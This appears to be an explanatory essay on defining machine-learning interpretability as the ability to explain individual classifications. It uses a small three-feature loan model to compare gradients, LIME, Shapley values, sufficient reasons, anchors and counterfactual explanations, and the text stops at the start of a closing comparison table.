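# Defining interpretability as the ability to explain a model's individual classifications

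## Classifiers, their decisions, and what it means to explain one

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which people can understand a model. Researchers have never agreed on what about the model people have to understand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers used the word for several different properties, often without defining it. One influential definition, here called the per-decision definition, is that a model is interpretable if someone can explain its individual classifications, for example why it marked one email as spam or turned down one loan application. A competing definition, decomposability, requires every part of the model to make intuitive sense. Choosing between them requires a clear idea of what a classification is and what an explanation of it could be about.

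### From features to a class

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, using a rule learned from data rather than written by hand. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens and colleagues (2009) describe the standard task as using data points with known labels to learn a function that predicts the labels of points that have none. Each data point is a list of features, which are measured properties of the input, such as a borrower's salary or the brightness of a pixel. In a real example Lipton gives from the American credit-scoring company FICO, the features include the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments. Each quantity is cut into ranges and recorded as a set of yes/no variables.

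Most classifiers first compute a score, a number for how strongly the input supports a class, and then convert the score into a class. With two classes, the model's score is usually compared with a threshold. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes a lending model that estimates the probability that an applicant will repay. The lender approves the application if the estimate exceeds a threshold τ. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses scores from −1 to 1, and the sign determines the class. With more than two classes, a model typically computes one score for each and picks the class with the highest. The decision function is the whole rule, learned from data, that turns an input into a score and the score into a class.

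The threshold τ in that rule often comes from policy rather than data. It sets how much risk of error the lender accepts, and Freiesleben and colleagues regard choosing it as an ethical decision. Suppose the model estimates an applicant's chance of repaying at 0.78. She fails at τ = 0.8 but passes at τ = 0.75, although neither she nor the estimate has changed.

The score also carries more information than the class, since one failed applicant may lie just under the line and another far below it. An explanation can therefore be of the score or of the class, and it matters which. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use the score the model gives its predicted class, expressed as a probability or logit (the logarithm of the odds). They keep that class fixed when they examine how the model scores other inputs.

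### A loan model with three features

A very small classifier is enough to make these ideas concrete. It has three yes/no features: steady income (I), existing debt (D) and a guarantor (G), meaning someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not. The model approves an application if G holds, or if I holds and D does not. Writing yes as 1 and no as 0, its score is

score = G + (1 − G) · I · (1 − D),

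which is always 1 or 0, and the model approves when the score is above one half. Three yes/no features allow eight possible applicants.

| Steady income (I) | Existing debt (D) | Guarantor (G) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | refuse |
| no | no | yes | 1 | approve |
| **no** | **yes** | **no** | **0** | **refuse (the applicant)** |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | approve |
| yes | no | no | 1 | approve |
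| yes | no | yes | 1 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 0 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | approve |

The applicant whose refusal needs explaining has existing debt, no steady income and no guarantor. In this model, debt changes the decision only for people who have a steady income and no guarantor.

The example is unrealistic in that anyone can read the model's complete behaviour off a table. With thirty yes/no features, the table would have more than a billion rows, and with continuous features, no finite table could list every possible input.

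### Types of model

Quite different kinds of model can produce the same eight decisions. A decision tree applies a series of tests, each usually on one feature, and assigns a class at the end of the path. A tree for the loan example could first test whether the applicant has a guarantor, then test income for applicants without one, and then test debt for those of them with a steady income.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the products. Weights of 2 for G, 1 for I and −1 for D, with a threshold of one half, reproduce every decision in the table, and the applicant's sum is −1. Logistic regression, which FICO chose partly because it considered the method interpretable, is a linear model that passes the sum through a curve to get a probability. Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, call the product of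 a feature's weight and its value the feature's effect on that prediction. For the applicant, debt has an effect of −1, while income and a guarantor, both of which she lacks, have an effect of zero.

The tree and the linear model make the same decision for every possible applicant, even though the tree consists of questions and the linear model of weights. Someone who knew only the decisions could not tell which model made them.

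An additive model is a sum of one-feature functions. A linear model is the special case in which every function is a straight line. In general the functions can have any shape, so a lender's estimate of risk could fall with age up to forty and rise again after sixty. But an additive model cannot let one feature's effect on the score depend on another feature, so it cannot reproduce the 0-or-1 score in the table, where debt lowers some applicants' scores by a full point and leaves others unchanged. It can still get all eight classes right, as the linear model does, because the class depends only on whether the score passes the threshold.

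A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the labelled examples instead of using a formula of this kind. To classify a new input, it finds the few examples that most resemble it and returns the most common class among them.

A neural network passes the input through layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. According to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, and no person could follow the exact path from input to output.

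### Local, global and post-hoc explanations

A local explanation describes what a model did with one input, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves over all inputs. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines this difference precisely for explanations that use a simple model to imitate a complicated one. A global explanation has to imitate the complicated model well across the whole region of inputs on which people intend to use it, while a local one has to do so only within some distance r of the input being explained.

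In the loan example, whether an explanation is accurate depends on r. Let the distance between two applicants be the number of features on which they differ. Four rows lie within distance 1 of the refused applicant: her own, and the three that change one of her answers. On those rows the model behaves exactly like the rule "approve if there is a guarantor, otherwise refuse," so the rule is an accurate local explanation. When r is 3, the neighbourhood is the whole table, and the rule is slightly wrong as a global explanation because it fails for the applicant with a steady income, no debt and no guarantor.

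People turn to local explanations because a model may be simpler in the area around a single input. Molnar's earlier chapter *Scope of Interpretability* gives the example of a flat's price, which may not rise in a straight line with its size. But for a particular flat of 100 square metres, adding or removing ten square metres may well change the predicted price in proportion. Lipton warns that local explanations can be unstable. A saliency map, which highlights the pixels whose alteration would most affect an image classifier's score, can look very different after a change to a single pixel.

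Explanations also differ in where they come from. A person can read some models directly, as when following the loan tree from the first question to the answer. Methods Overview calls this interpretability by design, because the training algorithm searches only among models of a readable form. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied after training, which leaves the model unchanged. According to Lipton, one advantage of this approach is that people can explain an opaque model without giving up any of its accuracy.

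*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out that the two distinctions are independent, even though most methods in that field, the computer analysis of tissue images, are both post-hoc and local. For example, the path that one applicant takes through a decision tree is a local explanation that needs no post-hoc procedure. A simple model that an analyst fits to a neural network's outputs over a whole population is post-hoc and global.

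Neither distinction is perfectly sharp. A model's readability depends on its size as well as its type, and Molnar would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable", if he used it at all, for very short trees and linear models with very few terms. He also gives an example in which the two sources of explanation coincide. In a linear regression, multiplying each feature by its weight and subtracting the average of that product over the data gives the Shapley values, which most people think of as a post-hoc method for dividing a prediction among the features. Here, anyone with the weights and the data can calculate them by hand.

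### What "why" can mean

When the applicant asks why she did not get the loan, she could be asking three different questions. She may want to know why the model gave this output, whether the output was right, or why people in her position have trouble repaying, if they do.

Suppose the applicant did have a guarantor, but the lender's file failed to record it. The explanation of the output would still be that the rule refuses an applicant whose file shows no guarantor, no steady income and a debt. That explanation of the model is complete and correct, but the refusal is still a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues list incorrect feature values among the grounds on which a lender should, by its own standards, reverse a decision. Another ground is that equally well-supported models disagree about the person. They also say a decision can be wrong in two ways, by misjudging what the applicant's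 true features warrant or by misjudging whether she would have repaid. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which argues for giving people access to evidence about algorithmic decisions, warns that an applicant can have "perfect explanation with zero contestation capability", that is, no means of challenging the result.

The confusion between explaining a decision and justifying it goes back to the rule-based expert systems of the late twentieth century. Biran and McKeown recall that showing users how such a system had reached its conclusion was often enough for them to judge whether to accept it, because they could follow and assess the rules. With learned models, they argue, explaining how a prediction came about no longer automatically justifies it. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) usefully define explanations as the actual reasons for a decision and justifications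 as good reasons for it.

Explaining the world is a further task, separate from explaining a model's output. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Patients with asthma did die less often, but because they received more aggressive treatment. "Asthma lowered the predicted risk" is a true explanation of the model's output, but a doctor who took it as a fact about asthma could do serious harm. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that explanation methods by default explain the model and not the world.

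The difference between explaining a model's decision and explaining the outcome it predicts is harder to see with loans, because the decision itself affects the applicant. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) discusses a bank whose model takes in age, salary, capital, open loans and number of pets. The bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have received the loan with £5,000 more in salary and two pets. This is correct about the bank's decision, since the bank uses the model to decide, but it gives no reason to think that pets help anyone repay. An applicant who got two pets might receive the loan and be just as likely to default as before.

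Under American law, creditors who turn someone down must send a notice of the "principal reasons", and Shanklin and colleagues read the rules as requiring those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the decision. The per-decision definition of interpretability also concerns why a model produced a particular output. A model could be interpretable by this definition even if it is often wrong and reveals nothing about why borrowers default.

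Even with this narrower scope, the refusal in the table leaves three questions. Is interpretability the ability to explain a decision like this one? Does explaining it require understanding the model's parts, given that a tree and a weighted sum reach the same refusal in different ways? What can we learn from the explanation about the model's other decisions when the full table is too large to print?

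## The definition and the case for it

Under the per-decision definition, the loan model is interpretable only if someone can explain its decision for each of the eight possible applicants, including why it refused the one with a debt, no steady income and no guarantor. The definition does not require anyone to understand the model as a whole.

### From average importance to single answers

Until the late 2000s, most methods for explaining a classifier described its behavior over a whole dataset, typically by ranking features by how much they contributed to its accuracy. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens and colleagues called this an "ensemble view" and objected that it doesn't explain the classification of a particular instance. They thought decision trees were the only classifiers that already provided such explanations. They also cite earlier work from 2008,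 in which Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko explained single classifications by measuring how much a prediction changed when they left features out.

Their experiment with iris flowers shows what an average can hide. The data give the length and width of the petals and sepals (the leaf-like parts around the petals) of 150 flowers from three species. The task was to tell *Iris versicolor* from *Iris setosa* and *Iris virginica*, which the researchers merged into one class. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier with four neighbours on 100 flowers, and it misclassified 4 of the remaining 50. For each test flower, they then used the gradient of a probability to find which small changes in its measurements would do most to change its class. The nearest-neighbour classifier outputs only classes, so they took the probability from a second classifier fitted to imitate it.

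Petal length and width together, or roughly petal area, mattered most. But setosas have smaller petals than versicolors and virginicas have larger ones, so the two species get the label "not versicolor" for opposite reasons. If an analyst averaged the effect of petal area over the merged class, the positive and negative values would tend to cancel, and the petals could look unimportant. A ranking that ignored the sign would still put petals at the top, but it would not show which way petal size counted for a given flower.

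A more realistic experiment in the same paper used 6,512 chemical compounds and a model that predicted whether each one causes mutations in DNA. An epoxide, a small ring containing an oxygen atom, usually raised the predicted probability. But in almost all steroids with an epoxide, it slightly lowered the probability, which a single importance figure for epoxides would have hidden. Chemists had known since the 1980s that steroids were an exception, so there was independent reason to believe the result.

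The loan model has a simpler version of the problem. Having a debt lowers the score by an average of a quarter of a point across the four combinations of income and guarantor, but no applicant's score falls by that amount. Debt lowers some applicants' scores by a full point and does not change the others, including the refused applicant's.

### How the wording changed

Several later works take their wording from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists know about explanation. Miller defines a model's interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a ..." and credits the definition to Biran and Cotton. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), however, Biran and Cotton had called systems interpretable if "their operations can be understood by a human", and Miller adapted this.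 The change matters because a system's operations are its inner workings, so the older wording comes close to requiring an understanding of the parts, whereas Miller's requires only an understanding of the cause of a decision. Later citations have blurred the difference. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021), for example, credits a phrase about "the causes of a prediction" to Miller and to Biran and Cotton.

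*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), which is about judging explanations of single predictions, adopted Miller's wording, calling it "simple, yet elegant". Molnar also recommends it in the textbook chapter *Interpretability*. Both add that one model is more interpretable than another if people find its decisions easier to understand.

Other authors use a different word for this ability, or apply "interpretability" to something other than individual classifications. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". Their definition does not mention decisions, and they treat knowing the reasons for a specific decision as one kind of interpretability, the local kind. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights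 and Discoveries* (2019), interpretability means making sense of the whole model, and only an "explanation" is tied to a given example. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, treats interpretability as a property of explanations, so in his usage it is a mistake to call a model interpretable.

Lipton considered two reasons why so many papers left "interpretability" undefined. Either everyone agreed on the meaning and nobody had bothered to write it down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it had a "quasi-scientific" character. After surveying the literature, he concluded that the term was ill-defined. He recommended that anyone who calls a model interpretable say which definition they mean, and that anyone offering post-hoc explanations state what the explanations are for and show that they achieve it. A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim also found little consensus, and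 complained that evaluations relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it."

Ten years later, researchers still disagree about how to define interpretability. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define it as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and say it is an open question whether their definitions are good. *GFGE* (2026) distinguishes the interpretability of a model, which concerns its structures or mechanisms, from the explainability of a result, which is the capacity to give an account of one output for a specified question and audience. The per-decision definition of interpretability therefore describes what *GFGE* calls explainability.

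### What the definition leaves open

"A decision" in Miller's wording could mean one decision or every decision. A neural network might refuse some applicants for obvious reasons and others for reasons nobody can summarise. Almost any model passes if one explicable decision is enough, but a single baffling case fails a model if every decision must have an explanation. "The degree to which" suggests something in between, perhaps the share of decisions that people can understand, but Miller gives no way to calculate it. The stricter reading fits the purpose better, because a person with a baffling refusal gains nothing from other people's refusals being clear.

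The definition also needs to specify who the explanation is for. NIST, the American standards agency, gives the example of a loan system. Its designer wants an explanation that will help improve it, while an applicant wants to know why she was turned down or, if she was approved, how to keep her good credit rating. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, points out that a model may be explainable in general but not to a particular community. Interpretability therefore depends on the audience as well as the model, since the same classifier could be interpretable to engineers but not to borrowers.

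It is also unclear whether adding a separate explanation tool makes a model interpretable. Miller counts explanations from such a tool as one route to understanding, and models whose decisions are inherently easier to understand as another. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that post-hoc explanations only approximate a system's outputs and come from a separate mechanism with no formal connection to the model. This is too strong as a general claim, because in the chemistry experiment Baehrens and colleagues calculated their explanations directly from the model's own probability function, which is a formal connection. The objection is stronger for the iris example, where they explained an imitation of the classifier. They acknowledge that this imitation method gives the same explanation for any two classifiers that agree on every label. It would therefore give the same explanations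 for the loan tree and the weighted sum, which make the same eight decisions.

The definitions also differ on whether an explanation must be true. Miller's, taken literally, requires it, because nobody can understand the cause of a decision by learning about something that did not cause it. Doshi-Velez and Kim's phrase "present in understandable terms" does not. Miller observes that if the aim is to win a person's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation might work better than the true one. Lipton regards this as a danger. He gives the example of American colleges that attributed admissions decisions to virtues such as leadership and originality. Journalists and social scientists have shown that these reasons often disguised discrimination.

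### An argument in three premises

The case for the definition is scattered over several works. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. People mostly need to understand particular decisions.
2. Nobody can grasp a large model as a whole.
3. Someone can explain a decision without grasping the whole model.

Therefore, researchers should define interpretability by single decisions.

One argument for this definition is that people need explanations of particular decisions. Miller treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and he concentrates on everyday questions about why a specific event occurred. People tend to ask these questions when something seems abnormal or unexpected, such as a refused loan. In the 2018 version of his paper, Lipton notes that an applicant might want the reasons to strengthen her next application, or to contest the decision if it rested on a false premise.

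But many people want to understand how a model behaves across many cases. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that local explanations suit someone who needs to justify a decision, and that scientific understanding or detecting bias may call for global ones. Ward, in *interpretability techniques*, makes a similar distinction for safety. After an accident, investigators want to know what went wrong with one decision, but the people trying to prevent the next accident need to predict the system's future decisions. Miller cites the psychologist Fritz Heider, who held that people look for explanations to form a stable picture they can use for prediction and control. Even the applicant may want such a picture, because if she intends to reapply, she needs to know what the model will do with a different application.

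Defenders of the definition can reply that people can get general knowledge by combining many single explanations. When Baehrens and colleagues averaged the effects of 142 chemical substructures over their 4,512 test compounds, nine of the ten substructures known to cause mutations ranked near the top. This works for an analyst who can collect thousands of explanations, although an analyst who averages them has returned to the ensemble view. An applicant normally gets one explanation, and she cannot tell from it whether the lender approved similar people of another race or sex. The premise is convincing for people who want to understand or appeal a decision, but much less convincing for regulators and safety engineers.

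**The size of models.** In the paper that introduced LIME, a tool that fits a simple model around a single input, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argued that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can reasonably be expected to understand it, even if they can see every weight. Demichelis quotes the passage and compares a complete explanation to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story, which is as large as the empire it depicts and therefore useless. This supports the premise that large models are too complex to understand as a whole, but it also raises a problem for the definition, because Ribeiro and colleagues were writing about a single prediction. If size alone can make one decision too complex for a person to understand, explaining individual decisions is not automatically easier than explaining the whole model, and a usable explanation must still leave things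 out.

A more basic objection is that developers choose to build opaque models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces the problem to standard training, which optimises for prediction and gives the model no explanatory variables tied to its predictions. Gambhir and colleagues also regard interpretability as a modelling choice. Günther and colleagues report that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for an end to post-hoc explanations because they can be "misleading and often wrong". Developers don't need such explanations if an inherently interpretable model would do the job.

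This objection is right about responsibility, but it does not show that anyone can understand a large model as a whole. Even a language model built for interpretability is far too big for that. Its design is meant to provide a reliable way to trace outputs to parts of the input, to concepts or to training data, and each such trace explains a particular output. The objection therefore mainly concerns whether the model itself or an added tool should supply the explanation.

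One argument for the definition is that people can explain an event without understanding everything that caused it. Miller gives the example of a bouncing ball. The full chain of causes leads back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can explain to a child why the ball eventually stops. Lipton notes that people regularly explain their own decisions without knowing how their brains reached them. His example can also count against the definition, because he adds that the process by which people decide may differ from the process by which they explain.

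The most serious challenge to the premise comes from Günther and colleagues, who conjecture that a decision function has useful post-hoc explanations for all inputs only if it is already simple. They prove a version of this for tabular data, where each input is a row of features. Suppose an analyst knows only that the model belongs to some very flexible family, such as decision trees of unlimited depth. For several popular methods, the explanation of one decision then gives the analyst no information about the model's behaviour on any finite sample of other inputs, because for every possible behaviour on that sample, the family contains a model with that behaviour and the same explanation. To learn anything about other inputs, the analyst has to know something about the model as a whole, for example that the tree is shallow.

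Explaining one decision also predicts others, at least on Miller's account of causes, in which calling something a cause means saying what would have happened without it. "She was refused because she had no guarantor" implies that the model would treat an otherwise identical applicant with a guarantor differently. Still, knowing something about a model falls well short of grasping it. A limit on a tree's depth, for example, is a single number. Günther and colleagues also show that a rule guaranteed to hold throughout a region is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, though someone has to establish the guarantee. This leaves a weaker form of the premise, that a person can explain a decision without grasping the whole model but usually needs to know something about it.

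Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that explanations of single decisions are useful and obtainable. Getting from these premises to the definition requires assuming that "interpretability" should name whatever most people need and can get. Physicists who want to know the structure of a model have no reason to accept this assumption.

### When every model counts as interpretable

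Baehrens and colleagues announced a procedure for explaining the decisions of any classification method. Taken at face value, their claim raises the trivialisation problem for the definition. If interpretability requires only an explanation, and the procedure outputs one for every decision of every classifier, then every classifier is interpretable. The word would then no longer distinguish a decision tree with three questions from a network with billions of weights.

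Their own method has gaps. Where the predicted probability is completely flat around an input, the gradient is zero and, as they admit, there is no meaningful explanation. A procedure without gaps is easy to invent, but its explanations may have nothing to do with the model. Suppose a lender's software explains each decision by listing the features to which the applicant answered yes. For the refused applicant it prints "existing debt", which is a plausible reason for refusing a loan. But the software never uses the model, so it would print the same words for any other model. In this model, clearing her debt would not have helped her.

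Methods that researchers take seriously can come close to this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found statistically significant responses because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper collects similar results from AI. Saliency maps, for example, can still look plausible after researchers replace a network's learned weights with random ones. A network with random weights has learned nothing about its task, so a map that looks equally good for both networks is not evidence that the trained network learned a reason for its classification. The map may still accurately describe what the random network computes, but a reader cannot tell by looking at it.

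Appealing to Miller's "degree" does not help much, because a tool that draws the same small bar chart for every model will make all their decisions look about equally easy to understand. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) accept this problem in their NIST report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Their basic principle requires only that a system supply some evidence or reasons, even if these are incorrect, uninformative or unintelligible. Separate principles require explanations to be understandable and accurate. A definition of interpretability meant to distinguish between models must include some such condition, and there are at least three candidates.

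One further requirement is that the explanation should take little computation. In the loan tree, two questions are enough to show that an applicant with no guarantor and no steady income will be refused, whatever her debts. Showing the same for an unknown model with thirty yes/no features, by trying every combination of the other 28, would take more than 250 million checks. The amount of computation can therefore distinguish models that are equally interpretable under the definition alone. But this requirement is no use on its own, because the software that lists the yes answers needs less computation than either method.

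Another candidate condition is that the explanation should be informative, meaning that it rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone left possible. The list of yes answers fails this test because it would be the same for every model. "With a guarantor, she would have been approved" passes because it excludes every model that refuses people with a guarantor, a debt and no steady income. Whether an explanation is informative depends on what its recipient already knows, as Günther and colleagues stress, so this condition makes interpretability relative to an audience. It also presupposes that the explanation is true, since a false one also rules out behaviour, including behaviour that the model has.

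The remaining candidate is faithfulness, which excludes false explanations directly but still allows useless ones. Günther and colleagues give the example of an explanation that repeats the model's output, which is perfectly faithful but useless. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, so requiring complete faithfulness would bring back the demand to understand the whole model, which the per-decision definition was supposed to avoid.

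## Five kinds of explanation for one classification

Researchers mostly explain single classifications with a gradient, a local surrogate, Shapley values, sufficient reasons or a counterfactual. The loan model is small enough to work out all five by hand. The refused applicant has no steady income, a debt and no guarantor, so her answers for income, debt and guarantor are (0, 1, 0), and her score is 0. All five explanations are true of the model, but they differ on whether her lack of a steady income contributed to the refusal.

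### The gradient of the score

A gradient shows how the score would respond to a very small change in each feature. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* defines the explanation of an input x₀ as the gradient, at that input, of the function p that gives the probability of the positive class:

η(x₀) = ∇p(x) at x = x₀.

The result is a list with one number per feature. A positive number means that raising the feature slightly would raise the probability, and a number further from zero means a stronger effect. For the loan score, p = G + (1 − G) · I · (1 − D), the applicant's three numbers are:

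- income: ∂p/∂I = (1 − G)(1 − D) = 1 × 0 = 0
- debt: ∂p/∂D = −(1 − G) · I = −1 × 0 = 0
- guarantor: ∂p/∂G = 1 − I · (1 − D) = 1 − 0 = 1

The gradient is (0, 0, 1), so only a guarantor would change her score. Income gets a zero because she has a debt, and debt gets a zero because she has no steady income.

A gradient can therefore point to something the input lacks. Baehrens and colleagues also found this with a classifier that sorted 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits into twos and eights. For one of the twos, the explanation highlighted the strokes that would have completed an eight.

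However, gradients depend on the formula for the score, and many formulas give the same decisions. If we replace G with G² in the loan formula, all eight applicants keep their scores, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, but the applicant's gradient becomes (0, 0, 0). The weighted sum with weights 1, −1 and 2 also makes the same eight decisions, and its gradient is (1, −1, 2) for every applicant. The problem is partly that derivatives measure the effect of very small changes, while a yes/no feature such as having a guarantor can only switch between 0 and 1.

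### A local surrogate

LIME avoids derivatives by experimenting on the model. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the program makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple model to those scores. The simple model is usually a weighted sum, and its weights are the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

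Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where f is the original model, the sum runs over the altered copies z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The factor π(z) = exp(−distance²/σ²) makes nearby copies count for more, and the analyst chooses the width σ. The question behind the method is which weighted sum best imitates the model around this input.

In one example, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

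Suppose an analyst fits the weighted sum only to the loan applicant's case and the three cases that differ from it in one answer. These four cases are just enough to determine the three weights and the constant, and the weights are (0, 0, 1), the same as the gradient. If the analyst instead fits the sum to all eight cases equally, each weight is the average score of people who answer yes to that question minus the average score of people who answer no. The differences are 3/4 − 1/2 for income, 1/2 − 3/4 for debt and 1 − 1/4 for a guarantor, so the weights are (0.25, −0.25, 0.75). With the exponential weighting, σ = 1 and distance measured as the number of changed answers, the weights are about (0.06, −0.06, 1.01).

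The applicant and the model are the same in all three fits, so whether income matters in the explanation, and how much, depends on how wide a neighbourhood the analyst chose. The explanation also depends on which features the simple model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", an explanation based on which patches of the picture are present cannot capture the reason.

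### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the gap between the applicant's score and the average score among her three answers. The method comes from cooperative game theory, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it as SHAP. Imagine learning the applicant's answers one at a time, starting from none. Each answer gets the credit or blame for the change in the expected score when it comes to light. That change depends on which answers are already known, so the method averages over every possible order. The contribution of feature i is

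φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out i, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the average score when the features in S are fixed at the applicant's values and the others vary.

To calculate v, we need a population. Let all eight kinds of applicant be equally common, which makes the features independent. Five of the eight get the loan, so the average score is 5/8, or 0.625. Learning that the applicant has no steady income lowers it to 1/2, because only a guarantor can now save her application, and learning instead that she has a debt does the same. Learning that she has no guarantor lowers the average to 1/4. No guarantor together with either of the other two facts makes it 0. The six possible orders then give these changes:

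| Order in which the answers come to light | Income | Debt | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, guarantor | −1/8 | 0 | −1/2 |
| income, guarantor, debt | −1/8 | 0 | −1/2 |
| debt, income, guarantor | 0 | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| debt, guarantor, income | 0 | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| guarantor, income, debt | −1/4 | 0 | −3/8 |
| guarantor, debt, income | 0 | −1/4 | −3/8 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−1/12** | **−1/12** | **−11/24** |

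The three values add up to −0.625, which is her score minus the average score. The LIME fit to all eight cases divides the same total differently. Its weights, measured against the average applicant, are −1/8, −1/8 and −3/8.

Lundberg and Lee give a mathematical reason to prefer the Shapley division. Only Shapley values meet all three of their requirements: the contributions must add up to the score, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination.

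But their theorem assumes that someone has already decided what counts as a missing feature, and that decision can change which feature looks most important. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with one particular successful borrower, who has a steady income, no debt and no guarantor. The starting score is now 1. Either losing the income or gaining the debt is enough to bring it to 0, so each gets −1/2. This is also a correct Shapley calculation, but the missing guarantor, which had looked like the main reason for the refusal, now gets 0 because the successful borrower did not have one either.

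Correlated features create a further choice. Lundberg and Lee define v as a conditional expectation, which takes account of what known answers reveal about unknown ones, and they treat independence as an approximation. Günther and colleagues use the common alternative, in which the unknown features vary as they do in the population regardless of the known ones. Suppose a simpler lender approves exactly the half of its applicants who have a guarantor. Its files contain another column that always matches the guarantor column, but the model ignores it. The conditional version attributes a refusal equally to the two columns, while the other version attributes it entirely to the guarantor column. *GRANITE* (2026), which presents a method for finding where explanations agree, uses a similar example to show that dependence between features can make explanations differ even when the model combines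 no features.

### Sufficient reasons and anchors

Instead of dividing up a score, we can ask which facts about the applicant were enough to guarantee the refusal. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, define a sufficient reason as a set of an input's characteristics that fixes the decision whatever the other features are, and from which nobody can remove a characteristic without losing the guarantee. The refused applicant has two:

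- no steady income and no guarantor
- a debt and no guarantor

Lacking a guarantor is not enough by itself for the model to reject someone, because it approves people with a steady income and no debt. Lacking a steady income and having a debt are not enough together either, because the model would still approve someone with a guarantor.

Darwiche and Hirth call a characteristic necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason, and they prove that changing one necessary characteristic and nothing else always changes the decision. Here only the missing guarantor is necessary. They also define the complete reason as all the sufficient reasons joined by "or". For the applicant it is "no guarantor, and either no steady income or a debt".

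The definition of "because" is unusually strict. A decision happened because of a set of characteristics only if that set is the only sufficient reason for it. The model refused an applicant with no income, no debt and no guarantor because he had neither an income nor a guarantor. No plain "because" is available for the applicant with the debt, but the definition does allow "she would have been refused even without the debt, because she has no steady income and no guarantor" and "she would have been refused even with a steady income, because she has a debt and no guarantor". From the first sentence, she can learn that clearing the debt would not have been enough.

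Exact guarantees are often infeasible for large models, so anchors provide probabilistic ones. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor as a rule that the input satisfies and whose precision is at least a chosen threshold τ. Precision is the probability that an input satisfying the rule gets the same classification. Coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule, and the search for anchors prefers rules with more coverage. For 400 decision trees that together predicted bad loans, one anchor was a FICO credit score of 649 or below.

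If there are eight equally common kinds of applicant, "no guarantor" covers half of all applicants, and the model refuses three quarters of those. "No guarantor" is therefore an anchor at a τ of 0.7 but not at 0.95, the value used in the *Anchors* experiments. At 0.95, the applicant's anchors are her two sufficient reasons, each of which covers a quarter of all applicants. Whether a condition is an anchor depends on the population as much as on τ. If people with a steady income, no debt and no guarantor hardly ever applied, "no guarantor" would also be an anchor at 0.95, even with the same model.

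### The nearest counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation gives an input that would have received a different decision. In the best-known example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a lender rejected a loan applicant because their income was £30,000, and would have approved the loan if it had been £45,000. Ideally, the explanation of x₀ is x₀ + v, where v is the smallest change that gives x₀ + v a different class from x₀.

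The refused applicant needs only one change, a guarantor. Without one she would need two, a steady income and no debt.

Wachter and colleagues argued that people can understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time without an explanation of the model's internal logic. They also warned that the smallest change may not be the most useful, since some facts about a person are easier to change than others, and recommended giving several alternatives. If the applicant knows nobody who could act as guarantor, the lender might count adding one as three changes. The nearest counterfactual would then be finding an income and clearing the debt, and the explanation would no longer include a guarantor.

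### Where the explanations part

The table sets the results next to each other.

| Explanation of the refusal | Income | Debt | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
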